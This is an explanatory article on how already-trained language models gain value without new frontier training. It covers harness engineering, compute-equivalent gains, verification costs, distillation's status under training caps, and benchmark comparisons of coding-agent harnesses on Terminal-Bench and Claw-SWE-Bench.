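# How already-trained AI models gain value without new frontier training

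## What stays fixed and what can still change

A large language model produces text by passing an input through billions of stored numbers, called weights, which are set during training. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the developer copies them onto servers to run the model, sometimes for millions of people. Developers can still change the product by writing better software around the model, connecting it to search engines and databases, adapting a copy of it to one line of work, or finding a cheaper way to run it. Each of these changes can make the model more valuable to someone without the enormous training runs that produce frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

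How far such improvements can go matters for policy, because some proposals would limit AI training while leaving existing models in use. Under such a limit, people would lose the benefits that depend on stronger models, which would be a fairly small loss if existing models could provide most of the benefit people expect from AI, and a large one otherwise.

### How training produces a model

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong, and it repeats this over a huge number of examples. Researchers also use the term "parameters", which means almost the same thing as "weights".

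Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but unrefined behaviour. Developers then refine it in post-training, where they may train it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones (reinforcement learning). Running the finished model to get an answer, called inference, does not change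 its weights.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. The effects of post-training and extra computation are hard to separate, so someone who wants to improve a model without training it may not get the full gain. "Reasoning" models, for example, use more computation per question because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, but developers also had to train them to use it well.

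### What training costs

The standard measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation on a computer). A simple rule from Kaplan and colleagues gives a good estimate. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. In training it must then work backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, which costs about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token. For D tokens of training text:

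training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. Six times 8 billion times 36 trillion is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure that *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists for the model. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *ÜberWeb* counts only the active ones.

The rule is an approximation that omits the work of relating each token to the others in the input. That work was small for the 1,024-token inputs that Kaplan and colleagues used, but it grows with longer inputs. Reinforcement learning also needs a different count, because the model must first generate the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass to generate the answers, one pass to score them with a reference copy of the model, and an ordinary training step. By the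 same arithmetic, the total is 2N + 2N + 6N, or 10N per token.

Inference uses only the 2N operations per token, so a model has to process three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before inference has taken as much compute as training. For Qwen3-8B, that is 108 trillion tokens. The compute for one answer is negligible compared with a training run, but the total for a whole population of users is not.

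A training cap is a rule that forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP. A pause is a period in which developers train no models more capable than existing ones, because of either a cap or a voluntary agreement. People keep using existing models during a pause.

### The software around the model

A model on its own turns one input into one output and retains nothing afterwards. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a login bug. *What is an AI agent harness?*, by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that the model may well identify a likely fix, but somebody or something still has to find the right files, make the edit, run the tests and try again if they fail. The software that does this is called the harness (older papers say "scaffold"). An agent is a model that takes actions in several steps through a harness.

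*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a typical harness. The harness first writes standing instructions, which include the available tools and any saved memory. It then assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. If the output is a final answer, the run ends. If the output is a tool request, such as a web search or a command, the harness carries it out and appends the result to the conversation. The harness condenses the conversation when it grows too long, and then the loop begins again.

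Definitions of the harness differ in breadth, which matters for measurement. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts all code and configuration outside the model, including the choice of which model to call. By that definition, a company that swaps in a newer model has improved its harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness more narrowly, as the surrounding system that controls what information reaches the model, what tools the model can call, where progress is recorded and when the work stops. Measuring what fixed weights can yield requires using the narrower definition and keeping the model constant.

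### Three groups of improvements

The channels through which an existing model gains value fall into three groups, according to what people change.

| Group | What people change | Examples | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights untouched | The software and information around the model | Better harness, retrieval, tools, memory, more attempts per task | None |
| Weights derived from an existing model | A copy of the model, an addition to it, or a new model that learns from it | Fine-tuning, distillation | Some, usually far less than for a frontier model |
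| Same outputs at lower cost | The way computers run the model | Better serving software, newer chips | Little or none |

Retrieval means searching a store of documents and placing the relevant passages in the model's input. More attempts means running the model several times on one task and keeping the best result. It is disputed whether this makes new tasks solvable or only raises the odds of success on tasks the model could already solve. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distil to get a smaller and cheaper model, but distillation is grouped with the derived weights rather than the cost savings because the student's outputs differ from the teacher's and may be worse.

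*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a definition that helps settle borderline cases. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, by whatever method. It mentions prompting (giving the model different instructions) as a technique that changes no parameters. The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superhuman AI, and they needed a definition that states could enforce.

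An assistant that keeps notes between sessions has the same weights from one session to the next, even though it may seem to the user to be learning. It saves a file about the user's preferences and past mistakes, and its harness adds that file to the input in the next session. The memory is part of the harness, which is also how *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classifies it. If someone deletes the file, the assistant loses what it had saved. The weights change only if the developer later trains the model on the accumulated notes.

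A small adapter is harder to classify, because the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a comparatively tiny set of new ones. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) mentions LoRA, the best-known technique of this kind, as a case where only a fraction of the parameters is trainable. An adapter belongs with the derived weights because its parameters are set by an optimisation process, even though the original model's file is unchanged. Scher and colleagues would also count this as post-training, a term they extend to all training of models that predate their agreement. Training an adapter saves less compute than its size suggests, because every token still has to pass through the frozen weights and the error signal has to travel back through them. Training one per cent of the parameters therefore does not cut the FLOP by 99 per cent.

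The most awkward case is a student model trained from scratch on an old model's outputs. It inherits none of the teacher's weights, but what it learns comes largely from the teacher. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, its training counts as pre-training. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act address the same ambiguity in their rules for adding up a model's training compute. A developer who starts from existing weights must include the compute that went into them. A developer who distils may leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but must include the compute used to generate the training text, unless that text is publicly accessible.

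The compute required can be large. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. Generating those tokens with a teacher that has a hypothetical 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly four times as much. The student can be grouped with the derived weights when tracing where its abilities come from, but it is a new training run for the purposes of a training cap, regardless of the teacher's age.

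### Capability, usefulness and value

When people say that a model has "got better", its capability, usefulness or value may have improved. Capability is what a system can do when someone uses it well. Usefulness is what it does in a given product, with the instructions, tools and information the product supplies. Value is what the result is worth after costs.

An experiment at OpenAI shows that a model can become more useful without becoming more capable. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave models work tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals to compare the results with human experts' work, without knowing which was which. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. GPT-5 could already inspect images, and the researchers wrote a longer prompt telling it to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The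 share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and its win rate against the human experts rose by 5 percentage points. The same model did worse when the researchers cut the task prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out where to find data and how to approach the problem.

The price of a correct answer is a natural starting point for measuring value. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates it by dividing the cost of one attempt by its probability of success. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds one time in four, a correct answer costs $4 on average. If the probability is zero, the price is infinite, even if inference gets cheaper.

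This formula leaves out the person who has to find out whether the answer is correct. With checking included, an attempt is worth making if

success probability × value of the task > cost of running the model + cost of checking

Suppose a task is worth $40, checking the result costs $18 and inference costs $4.

| Case | Success | Expected value | Inference + checking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
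| Starting point | 50% | $20 | $22.00 | −$2.00 |
| Better harness | 60% | $24 | $22.00 | +$2.00 |
| Cheaper inference | 50% | $20 | $18.40 | +$1.60 |
| Better harness that doubles inference | 60% | $24 | $26.00 | −$2.00 |

At the starting point, the attempt isn't worthwhile. With the same weights, it becomes worthwhile if either a harness raises the success rate to 60% or the cost of inference falls to $0.40. Some harnesses get their gains by calling the model more often, which adds to the cost of inference. As the last row shows, this harness can add at most $2 of inference before the benefit is gone. Even if inference were free, the success rate would have to be above 45% to cover the $18 cost of checking.

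Real tasks can depend even more on checking. For the average task in the public part of GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's work costs $361 and reviewing a model's attempt costs $86. They assume that the expert redoes the task if the model's version loses. Using the model then saves money when its win rate times $361 exceeds $86 plus the cost of inference, which requires a win rate of about 24%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, so using it made the work about a tenth more expensive. The small reasoning model o4-mini won 29.1% of the time and saved a little. Unlimited retries widened the gap, with GPT-4o nearly doubling the cost of the work and o4-mini cutting it by almost a fifth.

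The paper's ratios imply that an attempt by GPT-5 cost well under a dollar, so making inference ten times cheaper would have barely changed the totals, while halving the review time would have changed them a lot. These models are all more than a year old, though, and long agent runs can cost far more than a single deliverable. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In a separate check, experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables as catastrophic.

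Because the condition is a threshold, a small gain in capability can produce a large gain in value. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives this result for a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI and check the output, or hand it over unchecked. A small change in the AI's ability can change which option is best. In the $40 example, raising the success rate from 40% to 50% leaves the attempt unprofitable, but raising it from 54% to 56% makes it profitable.

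## Expressing gains as extra training compute

Ten percentage points on a maths test and ten on a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress, so scores alone do not show whether a better prompt helps more than a new tool. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. A technique with a gain of 5 raises a model's score as much as five times the training compute would have done.

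A reliable training-compute multiple would show how much training a better harness or a round of fine-tuning could replace. The published multiples are too rough for that, and most are for models from 2020 to 2023.

### How the calculation works

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and it scores p on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. With the enhancement, the same model scores p*. The researcher then estimates C′, the training compute a model would need to score p* without the enhancement.

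compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Finding C′ requires knowing how the score rises with training compute. The simplest assumption is that every multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. If R times the compute adds S points, and the enhancement adds E points, then

compute-equivalent gain = R^(E ÷ S)

Davidson and colleagues expressed the gain from a better verifier as extra training compute, using an experiment in which one model wrote many solutions to each maths problem and a second model, the verifier, chose which to submit. The experimenters trained one verifier on whether the final answers were correct, and another on human judgements of every step. Judging every step improved the score by about 8 points. With the answer-only verifier, a model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model. At that rate,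 each extra point takes about 30% more compute, so the 8-point gain is equivalent to about 8 times the pre-training compute (200^(8 ÷ 20)).

Most published results covered too few model sizes to draw such a line. In those cases, Davidson and colleagues looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on factual questions. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², a ratio of about 20. This is a lower bound on the gain because the smaller model did better.

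### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five types and took all their data from other researchers' papers. The table gives one technique of each type.

| Type | Technique | Estimated gain | One-time training cost, as a share of original training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
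| Prompting | Putting a few solved examples in the input | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a language test; about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval, a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Solution selection | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on school maths | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
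| Data generation | Orca, a small model trained on explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Prompting and scaffolding do not change a model's weights, while the other three types often involve fine-tuning. Orca's method also needs a stronger teacher, so it cannot improve the best model available. Another data technique avoids this limit by having a model write coding puzzles and solutions, then training it on the solutions that a computer finds correct. Davidson and colleagues put its gain above 22, although they compared it with a model that had no fine-tuning for coding.

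In its headline result, Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, reported gains equal to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. Its longer summary gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times, with one-time costs always under 10% of the pre-training cost and often under 0.1%.

The 1% figure leaves out the cost of using the technique. In the earlier example of a task worth $40, an 80-fold increase would raise the inference cost from $4 to $320. The figure also leaves out human labour. The step-by-step verifier needed 800,000 labels, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

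Some of the gains come from using more inference compute in place of training compute. When the developers of the coding system AlphaCode drew a million candidate programs per problem instead of a thousand, their 300-million-parameter model beat one with about 100 times its training compute. In recent tests, too, it is hard to tell how much of a gain comes from extra inference. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that the harness versions with higher average scores on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also cost more to run. The extra inference may have produced the higher scores, but agents that get further also play more levels, which could itself raise the cost.

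It is also hard to say how much a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* openly speculates that it adds a bit more than one standard deviation of ability within a profession, along with somewhat faster and more numerous copies of the model. One standard deviation takes a person from the middle of a profession to about the 84th percentile. The estimate assumes the broad improvement that more training tends to bring, so it would not apply to a tool like a calculator, which helps only with arithmetic, however large its multiple on an arithmetic test.

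### Why the multiples vary so much

On factual questions, Toolformer's gain was equivalent to over 20 times the training compute, and on another set of question-answering tests it was equivalent to about 7 times. It showed no significant gain in translation, even though it had a translation tool. An average of such results depends mostly on which tests it includes. Researchers also tend to publish results from tests on which their technique does well, which raises the estimates.

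A high multiple can also mean that extra training compute barely improves performance on the task. In the verifier example, 200 times the compute added 20 points. If it had added only 10, the same 8-point improvement would count as a 69-fold gain instead of an 8-fold one. Something like this happened with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned maths and science papers. When Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the straight-line method gave a 6-fold gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a 1.2-million-fold gain on the harder MATH benchmark. Davidson and colleagues considered some of these figures implausibly high and concluded that the straight line was probably wrong.

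Davidson and colleagues' estimate for chain of thought, in which the model works through a problem step by step before answering, depends heavily on which models they used. On PaLM, the gain was about 9 on two maths benchmarks. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so the extra compute had improved it less than it should have. With models that probably did not have this flaw, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. These benchmarks also involved less maths, which accounts for part of the drop. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one and the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05, although chain of thought had raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

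Expressing gains as a multiple of training compute works worst for harnesses, because for many agents no such multiple exists. A model without a harness cannot browse the web or run code, whatever its size, so no amount of extra training compute would match the gain from adding one. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many scaffolding techniques for this reason.

### Whether gains from several techniques multiply

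If a tool and a prompt each have a gain of 10, their combined gain might be 100, or hardly more than 10. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but found few papers that tested techniques both separately and together. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another and raised the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the additions lowered it slightly.

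Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024), in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, found an opposite result on HotpotQA, a test whose questions take several steps to answer. They estimated a gain of 4 from a simple agent called ReAct, about 400 from LATS, and about 1,850 from the two combined, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. They extrapolated all three figures from the scores of just two models.

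They wanted to forecast how much a fixed model would improve as people invented new techniques. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of frontier models and wanted to know what an openly released or stolen model might be able to do years later. They first converted each published gain into a guess at the gain on an "average task". They then gave most techniques an exponent for how well they combined with earlier ones of the same type. Toolformer, with a gain of 7 and an exponent of 0.3, multiplied the other tools' gain by only 1.8.

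To combine the five types, they counted the largest gain in full, raised the second largest to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.36, and so on, then multiplied the results. Their totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these totals directly gives about 860 million, while their formula gives about 45,000. The 0.6 was also a guess. They considered 0.3 defensible, which gives about 1,200, and also 0.8, which gives about 2.4 million.

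They estimated the trend at a factor of 10 a year, or between 4 and 40 depending on the same constant. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and concluded that the data were insufficient without new experiments. They also had not held inference compute constant, so some of the trend came from techniques that use more compute on every task.

They also thought nobody could find enhancements that would make GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would limit GPT-2's gain on that task to less than 10,000. The 45,000 from their own formula already exceeds this limit. They recommended that future work hold the base model fixed and track performance on particular tasks directly.

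### Gains that training has absorbed

Chain of thought began as a prompt that anyone could add to a model. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which had learned the technique in training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) gives a newer estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from this change. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Their central estimate across several tests and models was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement.

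Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so its gain can be divided between reasoning training and longer thinking. Assuming the model was its predecessor plus reasoning training, the two contributed about equally, which in a total gain of 10 is a factor of roughly 3 each. Extended thinking also made the output 10 to 20 times longer.

Training a model to reason offers no further gain to someone whose model already has that training, and prompting such a model to think step by step should add little because it already does so. The same is true of training models to follow instructions, which developers now do routinely. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned this way, had a gain of over 3,900 when people rated its answers, one of the highest in the 2023 survey. Ho and Denain predicted in 2025 that teams of agents relying on elaborate prompts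 will also be replaced by agents trained to work together (listed in Epoch AI's research index, *AI software progress*).

So the survey's multiples overstate what remains to be gained from a current model, though some harness gains are harder to train in. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained student models to match teacher models that used a harness. Students the same size as their teachers performed worse than them, but larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's explanation is that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a harness can carry out a search that a model with only a short chain of thought cannot.

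### Separating software progress from compute

Most newer estimates instead measure how quickly the compute needed to train a new model to a given capability level is falling. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses that it falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training, compared with about 3 in earlier work on pre-training. These savings benefit whoever trains the next model, so the estimates do not measure how much an existing model can improve.

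It is also unclear how much of the progress is independent of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the compute-equivalent gain as varying with the size of the training run. Ho reports one of its comparisons, in which the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer who only trains larger Transformers will therefore seem to be making software progress, and that part of the progress would stop under a training cap. However, the experiments were tiny by frontier standards, and Ho thinks that better training data also explains much of the progress.

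*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model that assumes investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute also slows software progress. Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* lists estimates of software's share of overall progress ranging from 35% to 55%.

The main annual figure Ho knows of for post-training alone is a threefold gain, an informal estimate that Anthropic published without giving its reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions a "purported" gain of the same size, which would raise one of its growth rates from 25-fold to 75-fold a year.

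A recent estimate that does keep the model constant is much smaller than those of 2023. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, and reports the result as a compute multiplier. With a more elaborate harness, Anthropic's Opus 5.0, already at its highest reasoning setting, became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, at 53% more total cost. The 95% confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so the harness may have made no difference. The multiplier applies to research work rather than the model's own training compute, so it is not directly comparable with the survey's figures.

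## How a harness changes what a coding agent can do

The effect of a harness is easiest to measure in coding, because researchers can keep a model's weights fixed, change the software around it and count how many of its programs pass their tests. This method works even for the many harnesses whose gains have no equivalent in training compute.

### One bug, step by step

Take the login bug again, and suppose that the website turns away users whose email address contains a plus sign. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reduces the agent's loop to three procedures that belong to the harness: C builds the context (the model's input), U carries out the requested action and records the result, and T decides when to stop. The loop repeats these steps:

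context = C(state)

action = model(context)

result, new state = U(state, action)

stop if T(new state) = 1

The weights matter only in the second line, so a designer who cannot touch the model can still rewrite C, U and T.

These procedures can be very short. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) started from a harness of 49 lines. It had a few sentences of instructions, one tool for running commands, and a loop that ended when the model replied without calling a tool. It didn't limit the length of a command's output or its running time, and it couldn't condense the conversation or recover from errors. An agent with a harness like this can fix the login bug, but it can also fail at any step.

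The model starts without a list of the project's files or the machine's programming tools. It can find them by running commands, but each command takes another call to the model, and a poor search may miss the file that checks email addresses. The harness can instead list the directories and installed tools in the model's input before the first call. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Meta-Harness* that this saves the two to four turns agents typically spend exploring.

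Designers must also decide what to keep in the context, which the harness has to resend with every call. A search for "login" in a large project might return thousands of lines. Resending them with every later call would add to the cost, and the context would eventually exceed the length the model can accept. Designers therefore have the harness cut long outputs and replace older parts of the conversation with summaries. When Xu let OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the 49-line harness, the model added both features. However, a summary may leave out a detail that the agent needs later, such as the name of the faulty file.

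To act, the model must write text that the harness can recognise as a command. Terminus 2, a harness from the team behind the benchmark Terminal-Bench, has the model write commands in a fixed text format and then parses them, so a misplaced bracket can make a request fail. Terminus-KIRA, which builds on Terminus 2, uses the model's native tool calling instead.

The format matters even more when the agent edits a file. The model can write a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, which must have the right line numbers and reproduce the surrounding lines exactly. Or it can change the file with an editing tool and let the software work out the differences. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods using the model GLM 5.1 on 350 issues from real software projects. With hand-written patches, the model resolved 19.3% of the issues, and 69% of its patches were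 too malformed for the testing software to apply. With direct editing, fewer than 1.5% of patches failed this way, and the model resolved 71.2% of the issues.

After the edit, the agent should run tests, but it often doesn't. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes work at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The most common failure there was that the agent wrote a solution, re-read its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. With the login bug, such an agent would never try an address with a plus sign. LangChain's harness intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work against the original task.

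If a test fails, the agent may get stuck on a bad idea. Trivedy saw runs in which it tried more than ten small variations on the same broken approach. LangChain's harness counts the edits to each file and, after a set number, adds a suggestion to reconsider. A time limit ends commands that hang, and if code fails to run, a retry rule returns the error message to the model for another attempt.

In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) had strong coding agents improve the software around a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. On a test of spreadsheet editing, most of the agents added a retry rule that repairs code after it fails to run. Average accuracy rose from 28% to 69% on tasks the coding agents had not seen. The agents could also change other things, including how long the smaller model reasoned, so the retry rule may account for only part of the gain.

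Finally, a harness can influence when the agent stops. LangChain adds warnings as time runs out so that the agent turns to testing before the limit. But rules about stopping can also waste steps. Terminus-KIRA shows the agent a checklist and requires it to confirm that it has finished, but any command the agent runs to check its work cancels the confirmation and brings the checklist back. Lee and colleagues report runs in which the agent had effectively solved the task and then spent 30 to 60 steps in this cycle. When their system tried removing the cancellation, the score went down.

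### From 52.8% to 66.5% with the same model

LangChain combined several of these changes in one experiment and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal. Each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests (Merrill et al., 2026, *Terminal-Bench*). OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex passed 52.8% of the tasks in LangChain's default harness and 66.5% in the improved one, a difference of about 12 tasks.

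In each round of work, several agents read the records of failed runs, another agent combined their findings into suggestions, and the team then changed the harness. It changed only the instructions, the tools and the code that runs before and after each call. Besides the directory map, the reminder, the loop detector and the time warnings, it added a four-stage procedure of planning, building, verifying and fixing. It also told the agent to follow file paths exactly and consider unusual inputs, because automated tests would check the code.

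Trivedy gives no separate figures for these changes, only for the amount of reasoning. The agent scored 53.9% with the highest of the model's four reasoning settings throughout, because it often ran out of time, and 63.6% with the second-highest. The final version used the highest setting for planning and the last check, and the second-highest in between. Almost ten points depended on fitting the model's reasoning into the benchmark's time limits. Trivedy notes that real programming work usually has no such limits.

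Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.6% in an earlier version of the harness, which the team had not adapted to that model. The team measured the 13.7-point gain with one model, on the same 89 tasks whose failures it had studied, and some of the gain would probably disappear with a different model or new tasks.

### One model in several harnesses

Buchanan, Linderman and Re have since found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and repaired them in version 2.1, as they reported in *Benchmarks as Software*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. In July 2026, the leaderboard for this version showed six models that a member of the Terminal-Bench team had run both in their maker's harness and in Terminus 2.

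| Model | Maker's harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% ± 2.2 | 78.2% ± 2.4 | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% ± 2.0 | 80.4% ± 2.3 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% ± 2.5 | 74.6% ± 2.4 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% ± 2.7 | 66.1% ± 2.7 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% ± 2.9 | 70.3% ± 2.9 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% ± 2.7 | 74.4% ± 2.6 | −8.1 |

The maker's harness led in five of the six pairs, by about 3 points on average. The margins of error overlap in every pair except those for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the maker's harness led in one of those two and trailed in the other. Replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 added about 9 points in either harness, more than switching harnesses did for any model in the table.

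Buchanan and colleagues found a much larger effect on the same benchmark. Switching the same OpenAI model from OpenAI's Codex harness to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when they raised the budget for each task, so the model could also solve those tasks in Terminus 2 but needed longer. A user who can wait would avoid most of this loss in accuracy.

*How good is your harness?*, also presented at ICML, statistically estimates how much of the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores comes from the model and how much from the harness. It concludes that choosing the best harness raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

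That result depends on which harnesses are in the sample. Many teams have built harnesses specifically for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Lee and colleagues list scores for Claude Opus 4.6 ranging from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in a harness called ForgeCode, though they could not reproduce the ForgeCode score from its public code.

Zheng and colleagues ran seven general-purpose harnesses with three models on the 350 issues of Claw-SWE-Bench, three times each. Every agent got the same task description, at most an hour per issue, and no internet access except to reach the model. The table gives the share of issues resolved and the total cost of model calls for one pass through all 350.

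| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% ($389) | 62.8% ($104) | 81.7% ($36) |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% ($338) | 60.9% ($87) | 79.8% ($50) |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% ($391) | 58.3% ($69) | 76.1% ($99) |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% ($513) | 56.8% ($91) | 76.5% ($41) |
| nanobot | 68.7% ($525) | 52.5% ($175) | 79.6% ($78) |
| GenericAgent, revised by Meta-Harness | 65.7% ($190) | 45.1% ($49) | 74.9% ($13) |
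| GenericAgent | 62.9% ($86) | 38.5% ($39) | 71.5% ($12) |

The best and worst harnesses differ by about 10 points with GLM and DeepSeek and by 24.3 points with Qwen. Hermes Agent scores highest with all three models. Changing the model within a single harness moves the score by 18 to 33 points. *Doc2Harness* (2026) quotes earlier figures from the same benchmark, which suggested that the harness and the model mattered almost equally, at 27.4 and 29.4 points.

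A standard analysis of variance on the 21 scores attributes about 77% of the variation to the model, 18% to the harness and 5% to how well particular models and harnesses work together. Leaving out Qwen, the weakest of the three models, raises the harness's share to about a third. These percentages depend on which models and harnesses are compared, and would change with the next release. Choosing the best harness over the average one adds about 6 points, and choosing the best model over the average one adds about 11.

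### Searching for better harnesses automatically

The engineering at LangChain was already partly automated. Lee and colleagues automated nearly all of it with Meta-Harness, which uses one coding agent, the proposer, to improve the harness of another model. The proposer was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. The search runs as follows:

1. The system tests a few existing harnesses and saves their code, their scores and complete records of their runs.
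2. The proposer reads through these files, looks for the causes of failures, and writes one or more new harnesses.
3. The system tests the new harnesses and saves the results with the others.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the best version, or several if some are more accurate and others cheaper.

A typical search tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds, and the weights of the model under test never change.

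Earlier methods gave the proposer much less to read, often only the scores or a short summary. Full records of the runs can also show why a harness failed. Lee and colleagues compared these three options on text classification, where the harness selects which past examples to show the model. The median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy when the proposer had code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it could read the full records.

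In one search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, the first two candidates each repaired a plausible fault in Terminus-KIRA, but both scored about 6 points below the original's 64.4%. The proposer found that both included a new instruction to clean up after finishing, and inferred that agents were deleting files the task still needed. Without that instruction, the loss shrank to about 1 point. After six failed attempts to change how the agent worked, the proposer instead added a description of the machine and its software to the agent's first input. This became the best version, and did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, mostly ones that needed specialised software, such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries.

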